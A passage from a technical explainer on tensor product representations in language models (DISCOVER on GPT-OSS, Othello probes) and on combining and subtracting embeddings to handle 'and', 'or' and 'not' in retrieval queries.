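We can also replace one filler without changing the others. Suppose the vector for "fox" is (1, 1). Subtracting the vector for "dog" gives (1, 0), and binding this difference to the chased role gives [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Adding that matrix to the one for "the cat chases the dog" gives [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Unbinding the chased role now gives (1, 1), the fox, while unbinding the chaser role still gives the cat. The matrix [[0, 1], [0, 0]] can be added to any sentence to turn a chased dog into a chased fox, so it is reusable like a word2vec offset, but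 it works only for the chased role.

### When role vectors overlap

Unbinding was this simple because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If chased were (0.6, 0.8) instead, its cosine with chaser would be 0.6. The matrix for "the cat chases the dog" would become [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and multiplying it by chaser would give (1, 0.6), which is the cat vector plus 0.6 times the dog vector.

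As with any overlapping features, the leak disappears if we read with a vector at right angles to the unwanted role's vector. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), and reading with it gives (1, 0), the cat alone. For the chased role, it is (0, 1.25). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) finds such unbinding vectors by inverting the matrix of role vectors. The more the roles overlap, the longer the unbinding vectors become and the more they amplify noise.

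Exact unbinding requires that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so each role vector needs at least as many numbers as there are roles. If there are more roles than numbers, some leakage from other fillers remains, although the right filler may still be the closest match. If both roles had the same vector (1, 0), both sentences would give [[1, 0], [1, 0]], and the order would be lost again.

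### Fitting the structure to a network

Smolensky's scheme describes how someone could design a network to store structure. Whether ordinary training leads to something similar is a separate question, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied with a method called DISCOVER. McCoy had introduced it in 2019, with Smolensky and others, to analyse recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The new paper extends it to large language models. The method has four steps:

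1. Choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to every item in the input.
2. Train one vector per filler, one vector per role, a matrix W and a vector b, so that the formula below comes as close as possible to the network's own vector E.
3. Put the result of the formula in place of E and let the rest of the network run.
4. Count how often the output is correct on inputs that the training did not use.

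The formula, in which ⊗ stands for the multiplication that binds a filler f to a role r, is

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The matrix W converts the table of products to the length of a hidden state. For the language model GPT-OSS, each filler has 100 numbers and each role has 50, so W converts 5,000 products into 2,880 numbers.

The simplest test used small recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, all ten copies of the network gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time. Counting only from the end worked almost as well, but counting only from the start worked badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. Giving all letters the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, failed.

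Two results suggest that the formula's fit is not just a product of its flexibility. When the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, so that the input order no longer mattered, the plain sum became a reasonably good approximation. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse than one that counted its position from both ends, even though the neighbour scheme had 729 roles and the other had 21.

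### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues then turned to GPT-OSS-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They chose six tasks with a clear structure:

- calculations such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, where the model picks the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program that changes a list of letters
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
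- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes/no question

They fitted a separate formula for each layer and used its outputs to replace the hidden states of all tokens that could differ between prompts. The fixed instructions and solved examples kept their original hidden states. GPT-OSS therefore had to answer from the formulas' version of the question.

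The role schemes differed in what they assumed a hidden state contains. For the word "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", the five schemes assume the following:

| Role scheme | Assumed content of the hidden state for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
| Linear position, own token only | "helped", with two words before it |
| Linear position, all tokens so far | "The", "spy" and "helped", each with its position from both ends |
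| Task-specific, own token only | "helped" as the verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject and "helped" as the verb, each paired with the current token's own role |

In arithmetic, a number's task-specific roles include which number it is, whether it is negative and which operators came before it. In code, a role might be the second letter of the list x.

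The last scheme in the table gave the best results on all six tasks. GPT-OSS by itself was right 76% of the time on syllogisms, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the others. Replacing its hidden states with the formula changed its accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task, and the largest change was in arithmetic. A hidden state therefore seems to hold information about earlier tokens and their roles as well as its own token and role.

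Linear position did nearly as well on the three language tasks, so the fit alone is weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles there. The task-specific scheme also had somewhat more roles on those tasks, for example 1,130 against 993 for passives. On syllogisms, it had fewer roles but still fitted better.

### Changing one part of the input

If a hidden state is a sum of bound pairs, we should be able to subtract one pair, add another and get the answer to a different question. McCoy and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS's own hidden states, using the vectors from the fitted formula. For example, given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. They subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer to −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4. Such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time.

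Under the best role scheme, every token after the 3 also contains a trace of it, so the edit covers all these tokens at all layers. Changing a word's role works the same way. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the edit subtracts "polite" as the object's adjective and adds it as the subject's adjective. The prompt stays the same, but the model should answer as if "polite" had moved.

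McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each. On average, GPT-OSS gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time. The results for some of the edits were:

| Edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
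| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Editing a pair changes the answer in the predicted way, so the model uses at least some of the information the formula describes. By contrast, deleting the nesting depth did not reduce accuracy in Sharma and colleagues' bracket models.

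Edits that replace a word are weaker evidence than edits that change a role. The 25 layers that McCoy and colleagues count include the input embeddings, and replacing 3 with 8 there is much like typing 8 in the prompt. We would therefore expect the edit to work even if the higher layers had no such structure. The success rate hardly fell when they edited only the hidden states of the replaced token and not the traces in later tokens.

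Moving "polite" can't work this way because the word's input embedding is the same in every position. GPT-OSS adds no position vector to the embedding and uses position only when its attention blocks compare tokens. When McCoy and colleagues applied role changes only to the moved word, the changes succeeded substantially less often. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over many tokens, and role changes work only if the formula predicts that information well across them.

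### Position or grammar

Moving an adjective changes its place in the word order as well as its grammatical role, so the edits might only be changing positions. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

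In both sentences, "popular" moves from the fifth word to the eighth. But in one it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the other from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only position, the vector computed for one sentence would also work in the other.

With prepositional phrases like these, the matching vector worked in 94 to 100% of cases and the vector from the other sentence in 0 to 7%. With relative clauses, such as "the professor who advises the ambassador", the matching vector worked in at least 98% of cases, but the vector from the other sentence also worked in up to 61%. So grammatical structure matters in every comparison, but it matters less for relative clauses, perhaps because linear position also plays a part.

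The hidden state of a sentence's final full stop may encode the sentence mainly by word order, while other tokens carry more of the grammar. In a separate experiment on seven language models, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the whole sentence from this hidden state. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on linear position fitted these states much better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to produce a parse of the sentence.

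Oddly, the decoder in this experiment reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real hidden states of GPT-OSS's middle layer but 96% from the formula's approximations. McCoy and colleagues think that the real states follow the structure with some noise, which the formula removes. That is plausible, but the formula also computes its vector from the correct words and roles, so the vector can clearly encode information that the real hidden state contains only faintly. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the sentence the hidden state retains.

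### A good fit without binding

These results don't show that a model builds its vectors from reusable fillers and roles. The model might instead use a separate, unrelated vector for each pair of filler and role, as in the "cat as chaser" remedy. Subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's would change the answer just as well.

The formula can reproduce a lookup table of this kind if its vectors are long enough. In the cat and dog example, each of the four pairs has its 1 in a different corner of the matrix, so a suitable W could turn each pair into any vector. The experiments on lists of words used 300 nouns and 12 roles, with 300 numbers in each filler vector and 100 in each role vector. These were long enough for every pair to have an independent vector.

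McCoy and colleagues therefore held back some pairs. For example, they fitted the formula to lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. The formula can't predict the vector for C in third place if the network uses an unrelated vector for each pair. It can if the network builds the vector from C and third place, because the fitted lists include C in other positions and other letters in third place.

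They checked this reasoning on two networks whose structure they knew. One used tensor products, and the other had a random vector for each pair. When fitted to all the pairs, the formula matched both networks well. On pairs left out of the fitting, it still worked for the network with tensor products but failed completely for the other. So a good match on the pairs used for fitting is not evidence of binding.

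McCoy and colleagues compared the results on real models with a generous estimate of how often guessing would succeed. The estimate assumes that the formula gets all the familiar pairs right and is given the leftover items, so that only their arrangement has to be guessed. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs, the three leftover items can be arranged in six ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. For n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

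On GPT-OSS, the formula clearly beat this guess in all six tasks except arithmetic when there were several unfamiliar pairs. On the examples used for tuning, which had two unfamiliar pairs each, accuracy was 43% for arithmetic, below the 50% expected from guessing, 94% for syllogisms and 100% for the other four tasks. So although the edit that turns −14 into −34 works, there is no good evidence that GPT-OSS combines the number 3 with its position systematically. GPT-OSS may store numbers differently in different positions, or the formula may have had too little to learn from, since there are only ten digits and the test withheld three of them from each position.

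The method also needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary in order to find the reusable structure. For the full stops in three other language models, accuracy on examples with five unfamiliar pairs was 0% before McCoy and colleagues added the penalty and between 86 and 90% afterwards. The network with random vectors shows that the penalty can't create binding where there is none, but without it the formula apparently tends to become a lookup table.

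Even success on new pairs doesn't establish the exact form of the representation. Several other proposals for binding vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are special cases of the same formula, so DISCOVER would fit them too. A role scheme can also contain distinctions that the model lacks. For example, if a network only counted positions from the start, roles that count from both ends would fit it equally well. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's vectors look as if it had multiplied fillers by roles, not that it does so.

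A stricter test would combine the two experiments. We could fit the formula without "doctor" as a subject, then use it to insert "doctor" as the subject inside GPT-OSS and check whether the answer changes as predicted. If it did, this would show both that the model uses the pair and that the pair's vector follows from its parts.

### Tensor product probes

The same question arises for probes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studied a small transformer trained on Othello transcripts. Nanda and colleagues had already found linear probes for each square in this kind of model. The board's 64 squares are natural roles, and the fillers are the three states of a square: the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or empty.

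Ordinary linear probes need a separate direction for each combination, which makes 64 × 3 = 192 directions of 512 numbers. A tensor product probe instead learns one vector r per square, one vector f per state, and a linear map that turns the hidden state into a matrix B. The score for a state on a square is

score = rᵀ B f

which is the dot product of r with B times f. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe was right 99% of the time, like the ordinary probes, but had only 57.5% as many parameters. Compressing the ordinary probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. The savings therefore come from the division into squares and states, and not just from having fewer dimensions.

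Lee and colleagues also multiplied out the new probe's parts and recovered directions very similar to those of the ordinary probes. So 192 directions that researchers would normally study one by one share a common set of factors.

As with DISCOVER, a high score doesn't show that the model has this structure. Lee and colleagues replaced the model's hidden states with artificial ones, in which each combination of square and state had its own random vector, and a tensor product probe again reached 99%. Interventions that changed a square's state inside the model changed the model's predicted legal moves almost without error, but they worked equally well with ordinary probes, so they didn't settle the question either.

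The vectors for the squares provide better evidence. The probe's design includes no information about which squares are adjacent, yet for the real model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board. The distance in rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial hidden states. Part of the pattern therefore comes from which positions are common in Othello, and the rest must come from the model. Lee and colleagues still decline to claim that the model represents the board as a tensor product.

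### Deriving the linear methods

Zhang and McCoy make a broader claim, that tensor products explain why several methods for analysing language models work. They fitted the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations, 5 verbs and the roles of subject, verb and object. It accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models. From the fitted formula, they then built their own version of each method:

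- **Analogies.** The offset between two sentences that differ only in the subject is the difference between two fillers, bound to the subject role. Offsets constructed in this way did as well as offsets between real embeddings, or better.
- **Linear probes.** To read the subject, we undo W, unbind the subject role and compare the result with each filler. Every step is linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. These probes came close to the accuracy of trained ones.
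- **Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Zhang and McCoy built one with a direction for each pair, such as "actor as subject". It reproduced 92 to 99% of the variance.
- **Activation patching.** In this method, researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt into another and observe how the output changes. Zhang and McCoy calculated the copied state from the difference between two subjects. Across layers and tokens, the effects had a correlation of more than 0.999 with those of ordinary patching.

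These results show that one formula can replace several separate tools. They are weaker evidence for tensor products specifically, because three of the four methods need only a sum of vectors, one for each pair. Analogies and patching would also work if those vectors came from a lookup table, since any exact sum gives constant offsets. A sparse autoencoder could give each pair its own feature.

The probes come closer to testing binding, since they use a single set of filler vectors for all the roles. But Zhang and McCoy gave the role vectors more numbers than there were roles. In the patching experiment, the filler vectors had 128 numbers for 82 fillers and the role vectors had 4 numbers for three roles, which again is enough for a lookup table. An exploratory experiment is more relevant to the claim, because the formula also worked for pairs left out of the fit.

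Zhang and McCoy describe steering as consistent with the same structure, but they did not derive it, nor did they construct and test a steering vector. The edits in GPT-OSS come closest, but each replaces a known item or moves it to a known role. A steering vector usually represents a general property of the output, such as politeness, and it is not obvious which role that property should be bound to.

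## Searching with combined and subtracted embeddings

A dense search system embeds all its documents in advance. When someone enters a query, the system embeds that too, takes the dot product of the query vector with each document vector, and returns the documents with the highest scores. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. The ranking depends only on these scores, so anyone who can plant a document whose embedding is close to those of many queries can influence the ranking.

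The document vectors are fixed before the query arrives, so the query vector has to contain everything the user asked for. This works badly for requests such as "running shoes but not Nike", which name the thing the user wants to avoid. *NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. For an image of a dog, the query "dog but not giraffe" scored 0.26 and "dog and giraffe" scored 0.27. A possible remedy is to embed "dog" and "giraffe" separately and combine the vectors in a way that expresses the "not".

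### "And" and "or"

The simplest combination is a sum. If a and b are the vectors for the two parts of the query, a document d gets the score

(a + b) · d = a · d + b · d

The sum therefore ranks documents by the total of their two separate scores. Take two documents:

| Document | Score with A | Score with B | Sum | Smaller score | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
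| About both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One document may score high for A and low for B, while a second scores moderately for both and has the same total. Someone who asked for "A and B" wants the second document, while the first is a fine answer to "A or B". Searching with the sum of the two query embeddings ranks the documents equally, even if the sum is rescaled to length 1. Ranking by the smaller of each document's two scores would suit "and", and ranking by the larger would suit "or". A dot product with one query vector can't in general reproduce either ranking, so the system would have to compute both scores for each document and compare them.

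Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2025), in *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking*, tested such combinations on QUEST, a benchmark of queries that contain "and", "or" or "not". They used SPLADE, a learned sparse retriever whose vectors have one coordinate for each token in its vocabulary, with most coordinates zero. Each coordinate is the weight of one token, such as "birds", whereas a single coordinate in a dense embedding usually has no meaning of its own. The model learns these weights and also gives weight to related words that the text doesn't contain, so a query about birds may have some weight on "fly". SPLADE also scores documents by dot product, so sums of its vectors have the same weakness.

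The results are scored with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. The summed vectors scored 0.237 on "or" queries and 0.068 on "and" queries. Embedding the whole query as text gave similar scores, 0.243 and 0.063. The "and" queries are harder for any method because few documents satisfy both conditions.

Krasakis and colleagues improved "and" queries by adding a coordinate for each pair of tokens, such as "Colombia" and "Venezuela". Its value is the product of the two tokens' weights, so it counts only if a document has weight on both. Tensor products use the same multiplication to bind fillers to roles. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they used only the top five terms of each query. The score rose to 0.080. Training retrievers on queries of this kind did not help with "and", although it helped a lot with exclusions.

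Comparing the two scores document by document is also less effective than the table suggests. Vexler and colleagues tested dense text encoders with the standard rules of fuzzy logic, which take the smaller score for "and" and the larger for "or". With one encoder, BGE-Large, the average precision over six types of QUEST query was 0.0555, compared with 0.0648 for embedding the whole query as text. One problem is that scores for different queries are on different scales, so 0.5 may be a strong match for A and a weak one for B. But rescaling the scores to a common range didn't improve the result for this encoder, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

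### Subtracting what the user excludes

The obvious query vector for "A but not B" is a − b. Suppose a and b both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, for example a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Then a − b is (0.4, −0.8), which has a cosine of 0.45 with a and −0.45 with b. Subtracting b removes more than half of the query's similarity to A and makes the search favor the opposite of B.

We can instead remove only the part of a that lies along b. The projection of a onto b is 0.6b, so we subtract it to get a − 0.6b = (0.64, −0.48). This vector has a cosine of 0.8 with a and 0 with b. The next table shows how each query, rescaled to length 1, would score five documents.

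| Document vector | Query a | Query a − b | Query a − 0.6b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a | 1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Halfway between a and b | 0.89 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Same as b | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0 |
| At right angles to both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite of b | −0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |

In a search with a − b, the vector −b scores as high as a document exactly about A, even though −b has a negative cosine with a. Bansal and colleagues' sentence tests would not detect this problem.

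The loss grows as A and B become more alike. If the cosine between their embeddings a and b is c, the cosine of a − b with a is √((1 − c)/2). Removing only a's projection onto b leaves a vector whose cosine with a is √(1 − c²). For c = 0.9, these are 0.22 and 0.44. High values of c are common because people tend to exclude something close to what they want, and because crowded embeddings raise all cosines.

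With projection, the problem is instead that a document about both A and B still scores 0.45, well above an unrelated one, because matching B no longer raises the score but does not lower it either. To penalise B, we have to subtract more than the projection, which also removes more of A. All these queries have the form a − λb, where λ is 0 if we ignore the exclusion, c for projection and 1 for full subtraction.

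### Exclusion in sparse vectors

Krasakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for birds of Colombia that are not birds of Venezuela. Suppose the vector for birds of Colombia gives a weight of 1 to "birds", "fly", "Andes" and "Colombia", and the vector for birds of Venezuela is the same but has "Venezuela" in place of "Colombia". Subtracting the second vector from the first leaves only 1 for "Colombia" and −1 for "Venezuela", so the query is no longer about birds.

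Because each coordinate belongs to a token, disentangled negation can fix this by subtracting b only for tokens that have no weight in a. In the example, it keeps all four weights of the first part and adds −1 for "Venezuela". We can't apply this directly to a dense embedding, which has no coordinate for Venezuela.

The QUEST results for exclusion queries were as follows.

| Query vector | NDCG@10 | Relevant documents found in the top 100 |
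|---|---|---|
| Whole query as text | 0.132 | 30.7% |
| Full subtraction, a − b | 0.120 | 19.0% |
| Exclusion ignored, a | 0.233 | 39.0% |
| Projection removed | 0.235 | 37.9% |
| Weighted subtraction, a − λb | 0.256 | 37.9% |
| Disentangled negation | 0.258 | 39.8% |

Ignoring the exclusion worked much better than either writing it into the query or subtracting it fully, and full subtraction worked worst. Krasakis and colleagues think the benchmark overstates how well ignoring the exclusion works, because the collection has only about 300,000 documents and the wanted and excluded parts of a query usually overlap little. When the two parts were very similar, projection and disentangled negation clearly did better than ignoring the exclusion.

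Weighted subtraction nearly matched the best method. In a printed example about books on non-European monarchs, the weights imply a λ of about 0.25. The same example casts some doubt on the result for projection. "European" has no weight in a and a large weight in b, so removing the projection should give it a negative weight, but the printed weight is zero. The tested version may have set negative weights to zero, which would make it little different from ignoring the exclusion.

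SPLADE normally produces only positive weights, so it can drop an excluded word but can't penalise documents that contain it. Krasakis and colleagues changed the model to allow negative weights and trained it on NevIR, a benchmark of paired documents that differ in a negated clause. Each pair comes with two queries, and the model must rank the right document first for both to be counted correct. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The change raised accuracy from 23% to 43%. But for a version trained on QUEST, the score on queries without exclusions fell from 0.284 to 0.165.

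### Choosing how much to subtract

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, subtract scores instead of vectors. Their method has GPT-4o mini extract the excluded topic from the query. From "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport", for example, it extracts "Dayton International Airport". If q is the original query and t is the excluded topic, a document gets

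score = s(d, q) − β s(d, t)

where s is the similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the documents, and β sets the size of the penalty. Since dot products are linear, this ranks documents in the same order as a search with the single vector q − β′t, where β′ also takes account of the rescaling. E-SENS is therefore a form of weighted subtraction. It differs from a − λb mainly in starting from the whole query, which already contains some of the excluded topic.

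Kim and colleagues tested it on 3,452 exclusion queries, each with one correct document and one document about the excluded topic, in a collection of about 90,000. The results for OpenAI's larger embedding model were:

| β | Correct document in top five | Excluded document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 0.2 | 93.9% | 68.9% |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% |

A small penalty hardly affected the correct document, and the same was true with three other embedding models. With β = 1, the excluded document appeared in only about 3% of result lists on average, but the correct document was missing from 17 to 22% of them. At β = 0.3, the excluded document was still in the top five more than half the time, so the penalty makes violations less frequent but doesn't prevent them.

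Some correct documents, such as a film page that lists an excluded actor, mention the excluded topic in passing. The penalty lowers their rank, because a single vector for a document doesn't separate a brief mention from the main subject. Each query also needs a call to a language model and a second set of scores.

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, use regions of the embedding space instead of single points. They argue that no single vector can represent "not a cat", because so many different images fit the description. Their proof relies on the unstated assumption that the cut-off score can't be negative. A vector that points away from cats could give every cat image a score below −0.3 and every other image a score above −0.1, so a negative cut-off would separate the two.

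The method itself works as follows. On the sphere of vectors with length 1, the region for A contains every point whose cosine with a is at least t. We remove the part that also belongs to the region for B, and search with the vector at the centre of what is left. If θ is the angle between a and b, and α is the angle whose cosine is t, that vector is

[sin(α + θ/2) a − sin(α − θ/2) b] / sin θ

(The paper's equation adds the second term, but its pseudocode subtracts it, which matches the geometry.) The derivation uses regions, but the search again uses one vector, so we can compare it with the others. With t = 0.9 and a cosine of 0.8 between a and b, the vector is about 1.16a − 0.21b, a weighted subtraction with λ = 0.18. With the cosine of 0.6 used earlier, the two regions don't overlap, and the formula gives 0.99a + 0.02b, which is almost the same as searching for A alone.

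The gains fit this calculation. In one test, CLIP ranked the right image in the top five for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 47.9% of captions with an added exclusion. SpaceVLM raised the second figure to 55.1%, about the level for ordinary captions, so deleting the exclusion from the query might have worked almost as well. Average accuracy rose more, from 39.2% to 66.3%, when CLIP had to choose the right caption for a photo from four options, some of them negated. Comparing SpaceVLM with simply dropping the negated part would show how much of this gain comes from the regions.

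Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues leave the embedding model unchanged, so queries without a negation give the same results as before. For queries with a negation, the method needs a language model to split the query, though one with about a billion parameters was good enough. It also needs a value for t, which they tuned for each dataset. The best values were between 0.90 and 0.95.

### Scoring each document separately

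NSFL, the method of Vexler and colleagues, uses three scores for each document: one with A, one with B, and one with a single text that mentions both. For "A but not B", the score is

S(A) − g × (S(AB) − S(A))

The difference in brackets measures how much mentioning B raises the document's score. If the score rises, the document probably contains B, so the formula lowers its rank. The factor g is the document's score with B divided by the highest such score among the candidates. It makes the correction weaker for documents that have little to do with B.

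For an image of a dog, "dog" scored 0.35 and "dog and giraffe" scored 0.27. With g set to 1, "dog but not giraffe" scores 0.35 − (−0.08) = 0.43. In a second example, where the image also shows a man, "dog" scored 0.35 and "dog and man" scored 0.44, so "dog but not man" scores 0.35 − 0.09 = 0.26. The formula therefore raises the score when the excluded thing is absent from the image and lowers it when that thing is present.

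If g were constant, this would be another search with a single vector, equal to (1 + g) times the vector for A minus g times the vector for the combined text. Because g differs between documents, the method instead retrieves 1,000 documents with the ordinary query and then reorders them, so it can't recover a document that the first search missed.

For "and", NSFL doubles the full query's score and subtracts the larger of the two separate scores, unless the full query scores higher than both parts together. This lowers the rank of documents that match one part well and the other badly. For "or", it mostly takes the highest score available.

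Results for queries with exclusions improved most. On QUEST, average precision for "A but not B" rose from 0.050 to 0.075 with BGE-Large, and on a set of photos it rose from 0.32 to 0.51 with the larger BLIP model. On NevIR, BGE-Large's score rose from 25.6%, about the level of guessing, to 50.8%. Results for "and" queries were mixed. Precision on the simplest ones rose by 37% with BGE-Large, from a very low base, but fell by 7% with the image model SigLIP.

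Vexler and colleagues also compared NSFL with plain vector arithmetic, which handled "and" with a normalised sum and "not" by removing the projection. The figures are average precision over all six query types.

| Method | QUEST, BGE-Large | Photos, BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query as text | 0.065 | 0.328 |
| Search with the combined vector | 0.059 | 0.366 |
| Reorder 1,000 candidates with the combined vector | 0.068 | 0.418 |
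| Reorder 1,000 candidates with NSFL | 0.079 | 0.438 |

On photos, plain arithmetic accounted for most of the improvement. On text, searching with the combined vector worked worse than typing the query, mainly because sums did badly on "and" queries. The photo queries are for combinations of objects, such as dogs and giraffes, which may be easier to separate than the overlapping categories in QUEST.

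NSFL takes little computing time per document, but it needs the query in logical form and works only for a fixed set of patterns, not for nested conditions. Vexler and colleagues also warn that if the encoder associates an excluded concept with a protected group, the formula may rank documents about that group lower even if they have nothing to do with the concept.

### Switching off one feature

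Disentangled negation works because SPLADE's coordinates have meanings. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, can give a dense embedding coordinates of this kind. To filter a search, we then:

1. pass the query embedding through the autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest features and gives each a strength,
2. set the strength of the unwanted feature to zero,
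3. multiply each remaining feature's direction by its strength and add them up to rebuild the embedding,
4. search with the rebuilt embedding.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with E5-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Their autoencoder has 12,288 features, and each sentence activates 32 of them. To label a feature, they showed GPT-4o mini the sentences that activate it most strongly.

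In the main example, the researchers searched with the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." The first result was a sentence about safety and equipment repair. After they switched off a feature labelled "Industrial Safety", this sentence fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes to regulations and permits rose. Switching off the feature plausibly caused this change, but rebuilding an embedding can change the ranking even if every feature stays on. A search with the embedding rebuilt from all its features would show how much of the change came from the "Industrial Safety" feature.

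#### What survives reconstruction

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured the effect of rebuilding alone. They trained autoencoders on 8.8 million web passage embeddings from the retriever SimLM, then searched with the rebuilt embeddings. To test whether the autoencoders' features had clear meanings, they gave a language model nine passages that activate the same feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. MRR@10 in the next table is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the first ten.

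| Embeddings | MRR@10 | Relevant passage in the top 1,000 | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.411 | 98.6% | |
| Rebuilt from 32 features | 0.328 | 96.4% | 85.9% |
| Rebuilt from 128 features | 0.371 | 98.0% | 76.4% |

The relevant passage nearly always remained in the top 1,000, but its rank got worse. Keeping more features per passage halved the loss but made the features harder to interpret, so a user who wants precise filters has to accept worse rankings.

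Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, report almost no loss for a small Qwen3 embedding model, whose MRR@10 fell from 30.49 to 30.43 on a scale of 0 to 100. The reconstruction error was similar to that of Park and colleagues with 128 features, but the test was different. The Qwen3 model only had to reorder 1,000 passages that a keyword search had selected, while SimLM searched the whole collection, where many more passages could take the top ranks.

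We can avoid most of the loss by subtracting only the unwanted feature's direction, multiplied by its strength, from the original embedding. This keeps the part of the embedding that the autoencoder can't reproduce. Dong and colleagues used the same idea to add features. They found which features become stronger or weaker when a language model adds useful text to a query, then made the same changes in the hidden states of unexpanded queries. SimLM's MRR@10 rose from 33.4 to 33.9, but Qwen's hardly changed.

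#### How selective the filter is

Switching off a feature removes the intended concept, and only that concept, if the feature has one meaning and no other feature shares it. Neither condition always holds. One of Shin and Kim's features responds to Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero, so a user who wanted to exclude the club would also exclude the warship and the hero. A broad concept such as safety may be spread over several features, so switching off one would leave the others active. The feature directions also overlap slightly, with an average cosine of 0.04 between pairs.

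Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, provide broader evidence that such features affect search. They took query-document pairs from seven datasets and found the features active in both texts. Removing these features' directions from the document's embedding lowered its similarity to the query on all seven datasets, while keeping only these directions raised it. The effects were reversed for control features, which were active in the document but not shared with the query.

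The features therefore influence the score in the expected direction. But Cai and colleagues edited whole sets of features and averaged over many pairs, so we can't tell from their results what happens when a user switches off one concept. Shin and Kim give only individual examples of that. A direct test would measure how often excluded documents still appear in the results and how often wanted ones drop out, the two rates Kim and colleagues used for exclusion penalties.

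### Adding text to images

When a model embeds images and text in the same space, we can add a word's vector to a photo's vector or subtract it. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried this with the model OmniBind. Adding "wedding" to an unrelated photo raised the vector's similarity to "wedding" and barely changed its similarity to the things in the photo. Subtracting "baby" from another photo lowered the similarity to "baby" and also to "one year old", but not to unrelated concepts. The lower similarity to "one year old" is reasonable here, but it means we can't remove a concept without affecting those close to it.

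They also searched for images using edited caption vectors. Removing "a woman" from "a woman in a green field" retrieved empty fields, and removing "car" from "a red car" retrieved a red object that was not a car. These are selected examples, and they did not report a success rate.

Baia and Cavallaro used embedding arithmetic to explain why a classifier marks a photo as private. They took the vector for a text that names a concept, subtracted the vector for a neutral text such as "a photo of object", and rescaled the difference to length 1. This subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, including any component that text vectors share and image vectors lack. They then subtracted the rescaled difference, rather than the concept's text vector itself, from the photo's vector and checked whether the classifier changed its decision.

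Analogies between images are harder because we have to find the relation as well as apply it. *Multi-modal Reasoning with LLMs for Visual Semantic Arithmetic* (Xu, Ji and Chen, 2026) introduces a test with 18 relations and more than 1,500 pairs, shown as words or as generated images. In one task, the model sees two images and must choose the relation between them, such as "made of" or "part of". In the other, it sees three images and must name the fourth item of the analogy.

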